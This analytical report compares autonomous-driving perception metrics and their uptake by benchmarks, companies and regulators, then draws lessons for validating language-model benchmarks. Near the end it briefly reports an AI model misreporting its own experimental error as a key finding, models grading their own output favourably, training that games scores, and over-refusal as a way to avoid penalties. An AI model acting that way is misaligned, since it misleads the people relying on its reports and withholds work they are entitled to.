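| Outcome | Miles per model if B's rate is half of A's | Miles per model if B's rate is 10% lower |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 64 million | 2.1 billion |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 150 million | 5 billion |
| Serious injury or death | 3.4 billion | 110 billion |

Waymo's fleet added about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026. At that pace, if half the cars used one model and half used another, it would take 34 years to find out which model causes half as many serious crashes as the other.

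Counting all injury crashes would cut this to about eight months, but only if one model halves the rate, and two candidates for the same car probably differ by much less. The models may also rank differently on milder crashes than on serious ones. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear, and in Uber's records, other vehicles had hit the test car from behind in 25 of 37 incidents. The count would depend partly on how attentive the drivers behind the car were.

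The models would also have to stay unchanged throughout the test. After the pole crash in Phoenix, Waymo installed new software in every affected car within two weeks.

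## Which metrics researchers, companies and regulators use

Because serious crashes are too rare to rank two perception models, researchers and developers have to choose between models by other measures. A new metric can reach four levels of use: its designers propose it, other researchers report it, a leaderboard ranks models by it, or a company or regulator makes a release depend on it. Few of the task-aware metrics in the earlier sections seem to have got past the first level. The scores that have gone further include:

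| Metric | Reported by others | Public ranking it decides |
|---|---|---|
| mAP | Yes | 2025 RoboSense detection track |
| NDS | Yes | nuScenes detection |
| AP weighted by heading | Yes | Waymo detection |
| RayIoU | Yes | Occupancy challenge on nuScenes data |
| Safe mIoU | Yes, in a competition | ICPR 2024 segmentation competition |
| PKL | Yes, by nuScenes | None known |

### What the leaderboards rank by

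*nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025), a review by the dataset's makers, reports that nuScenes still ranks detectors by NDS. Since 2020 the benchmark has also measured PKL, which compares a planner's output when given the detected objects with its output when given the true ones. Philion (2020) announced the addition in *Implementing Planning KL-Divergence* and hoped that other leaderboards would adopt it too.

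The standard nuScenes software does not make PKL easy to adopt. PKL does not appear in the changelog in *nuscenes-devkit 1.2.0* (Caesar, Beijbom and colleagues, 2025), and the software does not install Philion's separate package. The nuScenes test server seems to have been working until recently, since *CAM3DNet* (2026), a paper on a camera-based detector, reports results from it.

The nuScenes leaderboard can break results down by class and distance, but Fong and colleagues keep these breakdowns out of the main score and the default view to reduce complexity. They point to KITTI, which has a separate ranking for each class and difficulty level. Most papers that use KITTI compare only cars at medium difficulty, and authors can pick the ranking that favours their method. A single score prevents this selection, but it doesn't show how well a detector finds the objects closest to the car.

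Waymo's *3D Detection* leaderboard ranks models by AP weighted by heading, averaged over vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. If *θ* is an object's true heading and *θ̂* the predicted one, a correct detection counts as

$$w = 1-\frac{\min\big(|\hat\theta-\theta|,\ 2\pi-|\hat\theta-\theta|\big)}{\pi}$$

Heading-weighted AP counts a box with the right heading fully, one at a right angle as half, and one facing backwards as zero. Waymo's page omits the "1 −" from the formula, which must be a mistake because a perfect heading would then get no credit. The penalty for small errors is mild. When Tanaka and colleagues turned every box by 7.5 degrees, the planning score fell noticeably, but heading-weighted AP would still count each box as 0.96 of a correct detection. In Schreier and colleagues' simulator test, heading-weighted AP predicted driving no better than plain AP.

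Waymo's ranking includes objects that returned only one to five lidar points, which are often far away or mostly hidden. Each counts as much as a car directly ahead, because the score does not weight objects by distance. Waymo also reports separate results for objects within 35 m, from 35 to 50 m, and beyond 50 m, but does not rank by them.

Cameras measure distance poorly, so a camera-based detector can recognize a car and still fail the overlap test. Longitudinal Error Tolerant AP, a variant developed for such detectors, first slides the predicted box along the line of sight to align it with the object, provided the distance error is within a set tolerance. With a tolerance of 10%, a car 50 m away can be placed up to 5 m too near or too far and still count as found. Fong and colleagues note that camera-based detectors can even outscore lidar-based ones on this metric. The metric is useful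 for comparing how well cameras recognize objects, but it is a poor guide to danger because a planner that receives a distance of 55 m instead of 50 m may brake too late.

Argoverse 2, another large driving dataset, has a detection score that combines AP with errors in position, size and heading. Argoverse's *AV2 2026 Scene Flow Challenge Announcement* (2026) covers a different task, estimating how each lidar point moves. Its example image shows existing methods failing to capture a pedestrian's motion.

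The choice between even the two most common scores can decide who wins. *The RoboSense Challenge* (2026) describes a 2025 competition with a track for detectors that must cope with changes in where the sensors are mounted. The organisers ranked entries by mAP alone:

| Team | mAP | Velocity error | NDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.784 | 2.57 m/s | 0.657 |
| Point Loom | 0.765 | 0.58 m/s | 0.688 |
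| Smartqiu | 0.743 | 0.62 m/s | 0.683 |

LRP won, but would have come third if ranked by NDS because its speed estimates were much worse. An error of 2.57 m/s, about 9 km/h, can make a stationary car appear to be moving slowly. The organisers did not test the detectors in driving, so the result does not show which of the three is safest. All the entries also had average heading errors above one radian (57 degrees). NDS treats all average errors above that level the same, so differences in heading error did not affect the teams' scores.

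### What new papers report

New detection papers still report the standard scores. *ExQuery* (November 2026) evaluates its detector on nuScenes using mAP, NDS and the five error measures that NDS includes.

The gains these papers report are often small. *CAM3DNet* beat an earlier detector, Far3D, by 1.4 points of mAP and 0.7 points of NDS, and its own NDS varied by about 0.3 points over three training runs. When scores are this close, a metric that weights errors differently could easily reverse the order.

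Some researchers now report driving results alongside detection scores. In *GraphBEV++*, Song, Jia and colleagues (2026) present a method that raised mAP by 8.3% over BEVFusion when a car's camera and lidar were slightly misaligned. They also compared it with five end-to-end systems, using nuScenes, Bench2Drive and NAVSIM, and report better planning. They describe both Bench2Drive and NAVSIM as closed-loop tests, although NAVSIM is only partly closed-loop.

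This approach keeps mAP comparable with earlier papers and adds evidence about driving. It doesn't require agreement on how to weight a missed pedestrian against a phantom car, but it takes much more computing time.

### How far RayIoU and Safe mIoU have spread

RayIoU, which scores the first surface that each simulated lidar ray hits, is now used outside the paper that introduced it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) used it as their main score in *OPUS*, where their largest model reached 41.2. It also helps rank entries in an occupancy challenge that the nuScenes team runs with the research group OpenDriveLab, which combines a ray-based mIoU with the error in predicted velocity for eight kinds of road user.

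*WorldLens* (Liang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) uses RayIoU to judge AI-generated driving videos. It runs an existing occupancy model on the videos and measures how well the model's output matches the intended scene. For other tasks it keeps the older scores, NDS for detection and mIoU for maps.

RayIoU has not replaced mIoU. *Easy3D-Labels* (Hayes, Sistu and colleagues, 2026) reports both. Its automatically generated training labels improved one occupancy model, OccNeRF, by 45% on mIoU and 49% on RayIoU, so the choice of metric made little difference to the conclusion. The nuScenes benchmark for labelling individual lidar points still ranks entries by mIoU, averaged over 16 classes.

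None of these uses tests whether RayIoU predicts driving better than mIoU does.

Safe mIoU, which penalizes confusions between very different classes more heavily, decided a competition at ICPR 2024, a pattern recognition conference. Shaik, Nagar and colleagues (2024), in *ICPR 2024 Competition on Safe Segmentation of Drive Scenes in Unstructured Traffic*, report that 34 teams registered and eight submitted final results. The top three results were:

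| Team | mIoU | Safe mIoU | Safe mIoU, traffic participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| KweenCoders | 68.32 | 64.73 | 55.07 |
| SixthSenseSegmentation | 68.54 | 63.52 | 52.08 |
| SemSeggers | 67.58 | 62.15 | 51.60 |

The runner-up had the highest mIoU, so the new metric changed the winner. But across the eight entries in Shaik and colleagues' full table, including two baselines, the two scores have a rank correlation of 0.93. The correlation is still 0.89 without the weakest entry, which came last by a wide margin on both scores. These results contradict the paper's conclusion that the scores are "not directly correlated".

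The results for single classes are more informative. On bicycles, the winner had an ordinary IoU of 17% and a safe IoU of −6%, while the runner-up had 12% and −20%. An engineer could use these scores to find a weakness that does not show up in a mean of 64%. But the competition did not test whether the winning model would help a car drive more safely, and two of its organisers had also helped design the metric.

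### What companies use to approve a release

Waymo researchers helped develop the Support Distance Error, and researchers at Motional, the company behind nuScenes, scored detectors with PKL. Neither paper describes a rule for approving software, so this research is not evidence that either company uses the metric it studied to decide releases.

Developers' public safety documents mostly concern the whole vehicle. In 2020, Waymo published an account of how it decides whether its cars are ready for a new setting. The process covers hardware, driving behaviour and fleet operation, and relies on engineering judgement as well as test results. Aurora, which develops driverless lorries, published the framework of its safety case in 2021. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The framework divides this argument into claims,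 for example that the vehicle drives proficiently and that it remains safe when something fails.

Neither document gives a minimum mAP or other perception score that a release must reach, or explains how much weight such scores carry in the final decision. The engineers very likely use them to compare detectors during development, since a full driving test of every version would take too long.

### What standards and laws require

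The main safety standards require an argument about risk instead of a benchmark score. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system is not good enough for the situation, such as when a camera cannot distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. Developers must look for conditions that trigger such failures, set their own criteria for acceptable risk and show that the vehicle meets them. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, calls for a similar argument about AI components in road vehicles, including the data used to train and test them. UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case for the autonomous vehicle and explicitly sets no pass mark for performance.

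This lets a developer use mAP, a criticality metric or closed-loop tests as evidence, if it can justify the choice. Two companies can therefore follow the same standard but produce perception evidence that isn't comparable.

Regulations that do set numbers mostly apply them to what the vehicle does:

- **United Nations:** Regulation 157, adopted in 2020 for automated lane keeping, includes a direct perception requirement. The original version requires the car to detect what is ahead at a distance of at least 46 m. Testers check this distance, along with whether the car avoids collisions in set situations.
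- **European Union:** The 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles suggest a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation as a guide for the whole system.
- **United Kingdom:** The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles aimed at a standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers.
- **United States:** The 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking, which covers ordinary new cars, requires them to avoid hitting a vehicle or pedestrian in set tests.

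The US rule also tests for false alarms. When a car drives over a steel plate or between two parked cars, the system must not add more than 0.25 g of braking, about 2.5 m/s². The rule thus assesses both missed objects and false detections by how the car brakes, as Kaul and colleagues' criticality metrics do. But a car can pass these few fixed tests and still fail in other situations.

One official list, the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, links NDS to safety. According to its entry, NDS "directly supports 'Safety'" because it measures how well a system detects objects. This claim is too strong, because NDS doesn't separate harmless misses from fatal ones. The entry also has no legal force.

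### Why the older scores have lasted

Comparability is the best-documented reason for keeping a single standard score. Fong and colleagues write that they created one leaderboard per task so that all entries would be directly comparable. They also found that results on the public validation data correlate strongly with those on the hidden test data. For 32 detectors across three datasets, the correlation was 99.7% on nuScenes, 89.8% on Waymo and 82.4% on KITTI. Researchers can therefore compare a new detector with published ones without submitting it to the test server. With a new metric, they would first have to rerun all the older models, which plausibly discourages them from adopting one, though this is an inference.

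Two documented weaknesses of PKL are its dependence on a planner and its sensitivity to the confidence cut-off. It is less certain that these weaknesses kept leaderboards from ranking by PKL. The three metrics that spread, heading-weighted AP, RayIoU and Safe mIoU, need only predictions and labels, which fits this explanation. But the Support Distance Error and EC-IoU don't need a planner either, and none of the leaderboards described here ranks by them. Support from a benchmark or competition organiser probably matters as much as convenience, since all three metrics that spread had it.

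The effort required explains the limited use of closed-loop tests better than it explains the limited use of new perception scores. Testing a single detector on simulated routes can take days, whereas PKL, one of the new scores, is a free software package and needs no simulator.

The best reason for organisers not to switch metrics may be that the alternatives lack validation. Fong and colleagues cite Schreier and colleagues' simulator test in favour of NDS over mAP, but the test was too small to show which is better. Plain AP also did almost as well in that test as any alternative. An organiser replacing either score would have little evidence that the new one ranks detectors more accurately.

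Researchers are also shifting their attention from perception to the whole driving task. Fong and colleagues report that progress on nuScenes detection is slowing, and want researchers to move from open-loop planning tests to closed-loop simulation. Motional's 2026 challenge uses 1,000 private test scenarios to score planned paths and answers to questions about unusual traffic situations. This shift gives researchers less reason to adopt a new detection metric now, but it can't explain why PKL did not become the standard in 2020, when most systems still had separate detectors and planners.

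## What the driving record implies for other capability benchmarks

Organisers of driving benchmarks have little evidence that a new metric would rank detectors better than the old one. Organisers of benchmarks for language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, face the same problem. Psychologists faced it long ago because they also test for qualities that nobody can observe directly, and they have separate terms for two questions that are easy to confuse.

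### Measuring the right thing and predicting the right thing

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it names. Criterion validity is the degree to which it predicts the outcome that matters to the people who use it. A typing test has construct validity if it measures typing speed, but it has criterion validity for hiring only if fast typists do the job better. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, uses the term predictive validity for roughly the same thing as criterion validity and treats it as one aspect of construct validity.

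The thick-surface exploit in occupancy prediction is a failure of construct validity, because mean IoU is supposed to measure how accurately a model locates surfaces, but a model can raise its score by filling the space behind them. AP measures detection reasonably well. The studies comparing detection scores with simulated driving tested its criterion validity, meaning whether it predicts crashes.

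Language-model benchmarks can fail in the same way. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The exam uses numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

### The argument from driving

Driving looks like a good place to check scores against outcomes, because people agree on what perception is for, a simulator can test every detector at the same junction, and authorities count crashes. Even so, researchers have checked few perception metrics this way. Benchmarks for "reasoning" or "coding" have a less clearly defined use, which is no reason to expect their scores to predict outcomes better, so they need at least as much checking as perception scores do.

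The argument is about how much checking a score needs before people rely on it, so it can be sound even if most benchmarks turn out to be good.

Its weakest part is the assumption that driving is the easy case. The simulators do make it easier, but crashes are so rare that Waymo's fleet would need 34 years to tell which of two models causes half as many serious ones. Language models fail at ordinary work far more often. If two models complete shares *p_A* and *p_B* of their tasks, the number of tasks per model that gives a tester an 80% chance of detecting the difference is about

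$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)\big]}{(p_A-p_B)^2}$$

Distinguishing a rate of 50% from one of 60% takes about 380 tasks (7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01). Grading 380 pieces of professional work is expensive, but a company can do it in weeks. Common failures are therefore easier to measure in language models than in driving systems, so language model developers have less excuse for not checking. For rare and severe failures, such as an agent deleting a customer's database, they have the same problem as carmakers, because measuring rare events takes a very large sample.

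Few driving metrics have been tested against outcomes. But the simulator test by Schreier and colleagues is the best reason not to be alarmed, because plain AP tracked collisions closely across detectors of very different quality. A crude benchmark may likewise be good enough to tell strong language models from weak ones. It is less reliable for comparing models with similar scores, where the restricted range could roughly halve its correlation with outcomes.

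### What benchmark designers check

Bean and colleagues looked for evidence of validity in the papers that introduce benchmarks. They started with 46,114 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and 29 experts coded the 445 that presented a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models:

| What the paper did | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Presented evidence that the benchmark measures what it names | 53.4% |
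| Compared it with other benchmarks of similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Compared the results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared it with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Fewer than a third of the papers included a comparison with a more realistic setting, which comes closest to a check of criterion validity. The 53.4% figure is generous because it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured what users want. All the figures are rough, because a second expert who coded 46 of the papers agreed only moderately with the first (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and everything since 2024.

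More recent audits also raise concerns. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI published reviews of eight benchmarks. It verified one, called three flawed, and lacked enough information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Eight benchmarks are too few to support conclusions about the whole field.

A score can be predictive even if no one has checked it, as AP's history shows. Some checks also don't test whether a score predicts outcomes. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, a 2026 paper, tests whether scores on 56 benchmarks agree with measures of similar abilities (convergent validity) and not with measures of different ones (discriminant validity). This can expose a mislabelled benchmark, but comparing scores with each other cannot show which one predicts outcomes, as with PKL and mAP.

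### Tied on the index, 17 points apart at work

Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into the Epoch Capabilities Index, but it also runs a test that is closer to an outcome, in which models do work that its own staff do. In the October 2026 round, six models each attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and research design. Each model had about the same context as a new employee, its own workspace and one attempt at each task without help. Graders scored the output against the criteria that Epoch AI uses for its staff, so 100% would mean that a model could take over the task.

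In November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported on newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI:

| Model | Round | Capabilities index | Work tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 169 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October | 166 | 65% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | about the same as Fable 5.2 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 174 | 82% |

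The two November models were roughly tied on the index but 17 points apart on Epoch AI's tasks. In October, GPT-6 Astra was three points ahead on the index but level on the tasks. In both rounds, Anthropic's models did better on the tasks, relative to OpenAI's, than we would expect from the index.

Chance could account for part of the gap. If a model's scores on single tasks vary by about 20 points around its average, the difference between two models over 11 tasks has a standard error of 20 × √(2/11), or 8.5 points. A gap of 17 points is two standard errors, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain. A tie on the index is also approximate. Epoch AI gives o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, a score of 147.1 with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5. The best score has been rising by 14 points a year, so the width of that interval equals nearly three months of progress.

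An overall index can also hide differences that matter for a particular job, much as mAP hid the difference between PointPillars and MonoDIS on bicycles. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra led the overall index, but Fable 5.1 led on software engineering benchmarks by 167 to 164.

Epoch AI's tasks are still a test, comparable to a closed-loop simulator rather than to real driving. They show how one employer would judge the output, but nobody measured whether the research organisation got more done. Epoch AI also removed a chart-making task after Fable 5.1 began producing acceptable charts most of the time. Removing it keeps the test difficult, but the average score then understates how much of the staff's work models can do.

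### No single planner

A perception model in a given car serves one planner, but the same language model serves users as different as lawyers and chip designers, who would each want models ranked differently.

Two benchmarks can both use realistic work and still rank models differently. GDPx has 206 professional tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law, biology and quantitative trading. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first, though they call it bad at software engineering. On Epoch AI's tasks, which are also realistic, the same model was well behind Fable 5.2.

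Designers also disagree about which work to include. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues built GDPval from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, in 44 occupations across the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. Kan and colleagues consider that approach a mistake because AI's effects are unevenly spread across the economy, so for GDPx they chose the fields where they expect advanced models to be most valuable. Neither choice is wrong, since an economist interested in the whole labour market has reason to prefer GDPval and an investor in AI companies may prefer GDPx.

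The argument from driving does not transfer easily to general-purpose models in one respect. A detector's score can have criterion validity for a particular car, but a general-purpose model's score can have it only for a specified use. This makes checking validity harder for benchmark publishers and more useful for model buyers. A law firm that grades a model on 100 of the firm's own tasks, for example, learns something it could not learn from any public ranking.

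Using self-contained tasks also limits what a benchmark can show. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval and two similar benchmarks in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expect progress on all three to accompany real usefulness, but argue that even high scores would not imply that AI could take over whole jobs. Their expectation about usefulness is reasonable, but it is a forecast of criterion validity rather than a measurement.

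### Higher hacking scores and flat incident counts

Comparisons between benchmark gains and real-world effects are harder to find, but cybersecurity offers one. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 157 on the version of Epoch AI's index that covers hacking skills, and by October GPT-6 Astra had reached 171. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, introduced data on cyber incidents as a test of whether such advances affect people's lives. The data showed that incidents had stayed flat since the arrival of Claude Fable 5.

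The index probably measures a skill that makes a difference outside the laboratory. In a controlled test, GLM 5.3, an openly available Chinese model that scored only 160, built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. It worked backwards from security patches that had not yet reached users.

The index thus seems to track a real ability, while the number of incidents also depends on who uses the models and how quickly defenders repair flaws, often with the help of AI. Waymo's crash rate is weak evidence about its detectors for a similar reason. Incident counts measure the harm that concerns the public, but they depend on too much besides the model to validate a score. A better check would be to give many models the same real software and count the flaws each can exploit.

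### Weigh errors by their consequences

Driving research offers some support for giving harmful errors more weight in other benchmarks. In simulation, average precision (AP) correlated more closely with collisions when near objects counted for more. A benchmark for coding agents could similarly penalize wrongly deleting a file more than choosing a clumsy variable name.

The objection to weighting errors is that someone has to choose the weights, and that choice can determine the result, as it does with criticality metrics for driving. With general-purpose models, the harm also depends on the user. Heavy penalties can reward excessive caution, because a language model could avoid them by declining difficult requests, much as distance weighting favoured defensive driving. Designers can reduce these problems by publishing errors by type, so that others can apply their own weights, and by checking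 whether a ranking holds under several plausible sets of weights.

### Validate among the best models

Benchmark designers should report how well a score predicts outcomes among the leading models alone, since those are the ones that people choose between.

Doing so takes many more models. By Fisher's method, a tester needs about seven models for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.9, but about 35 for one of 0.46, and no field has 35 models at the top. Comparing two leading models on several hundred real tasks, as in the calculation above, is more practical. This shows whether a particular gap in score reflects a difference in real results, though it doesn't validate the benchmark in general.

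Grading is the main difficulty. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that its tasks take more work to evaluate than those in most standard benchmarks. Using a language model as the grader is risky. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work.

### Report severity separately from the average

An average score can hide both how bad the worst failures are and how many tasks a model completes. A model that meets 65% of the criteria on each of 11 tasks averages 65% without completing any of them. Another model that meets all the criteria on seven of those tasks and none on the other four completes seven, yet its average is slightly lower, at 64%.

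Epoch AI's results resemble the first model. None of the six models in the November round met the standard for employees on any task, although two of Anthropic's reached the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low in a pilot experiment, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models being tested. A report with that error may lose a few items on a rubric, but if it were published, its conclusion would be false.

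Counting severe failures separately would also show when a model has offset them with a better score elsewhere, as a planner can on NAVSIM by driving faster.

Reporting severe failures separately has two drawbacks. With more numbers to choose from, developers can advertise whichever one favours them, which is why the nuScenes team keeps its breakdowns out of the main ranking. Severe failures are also rare, so their count is noisy. A model with none in 300 tasks could still have a true rate of 1%. A benchmark could keep its single ranking and print the number of severe failures beside it, with a confidence interval.

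### Recheck after developers optimise for the score

A score that predicts outcomes may stop doing so once developers train for it. The clearest evidence from driving comes from *Beyond the Benchmark*, where a planner collided more often in closed loop after training raised its open-loop score.

Language-model benchmarks face this problem even when nobody cheats. Developers keep the techniques that raise their scores on a popular benchmark, and Bean and colleagues point out that their methods come to fit that benchmark over time. Models may also have seen the questions in training. Scores on GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, dropped significantly when researchers switched to new questions of the same kind.

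Optimising for a score does not always make it misleading. The same planner drove better than it had originally once its developers changed the training method. It is hard to know whether a score has become misleading without repeating the outcome test, which is the most expensive part of the evaluation. Designers can save money by keeping some tasks secret and running the outcome test only when public scores rise much faster than scores on the secret tasks. This would catch models that have memorised questions, but it would have missed the planner's collisions, which appeared only when it drove.
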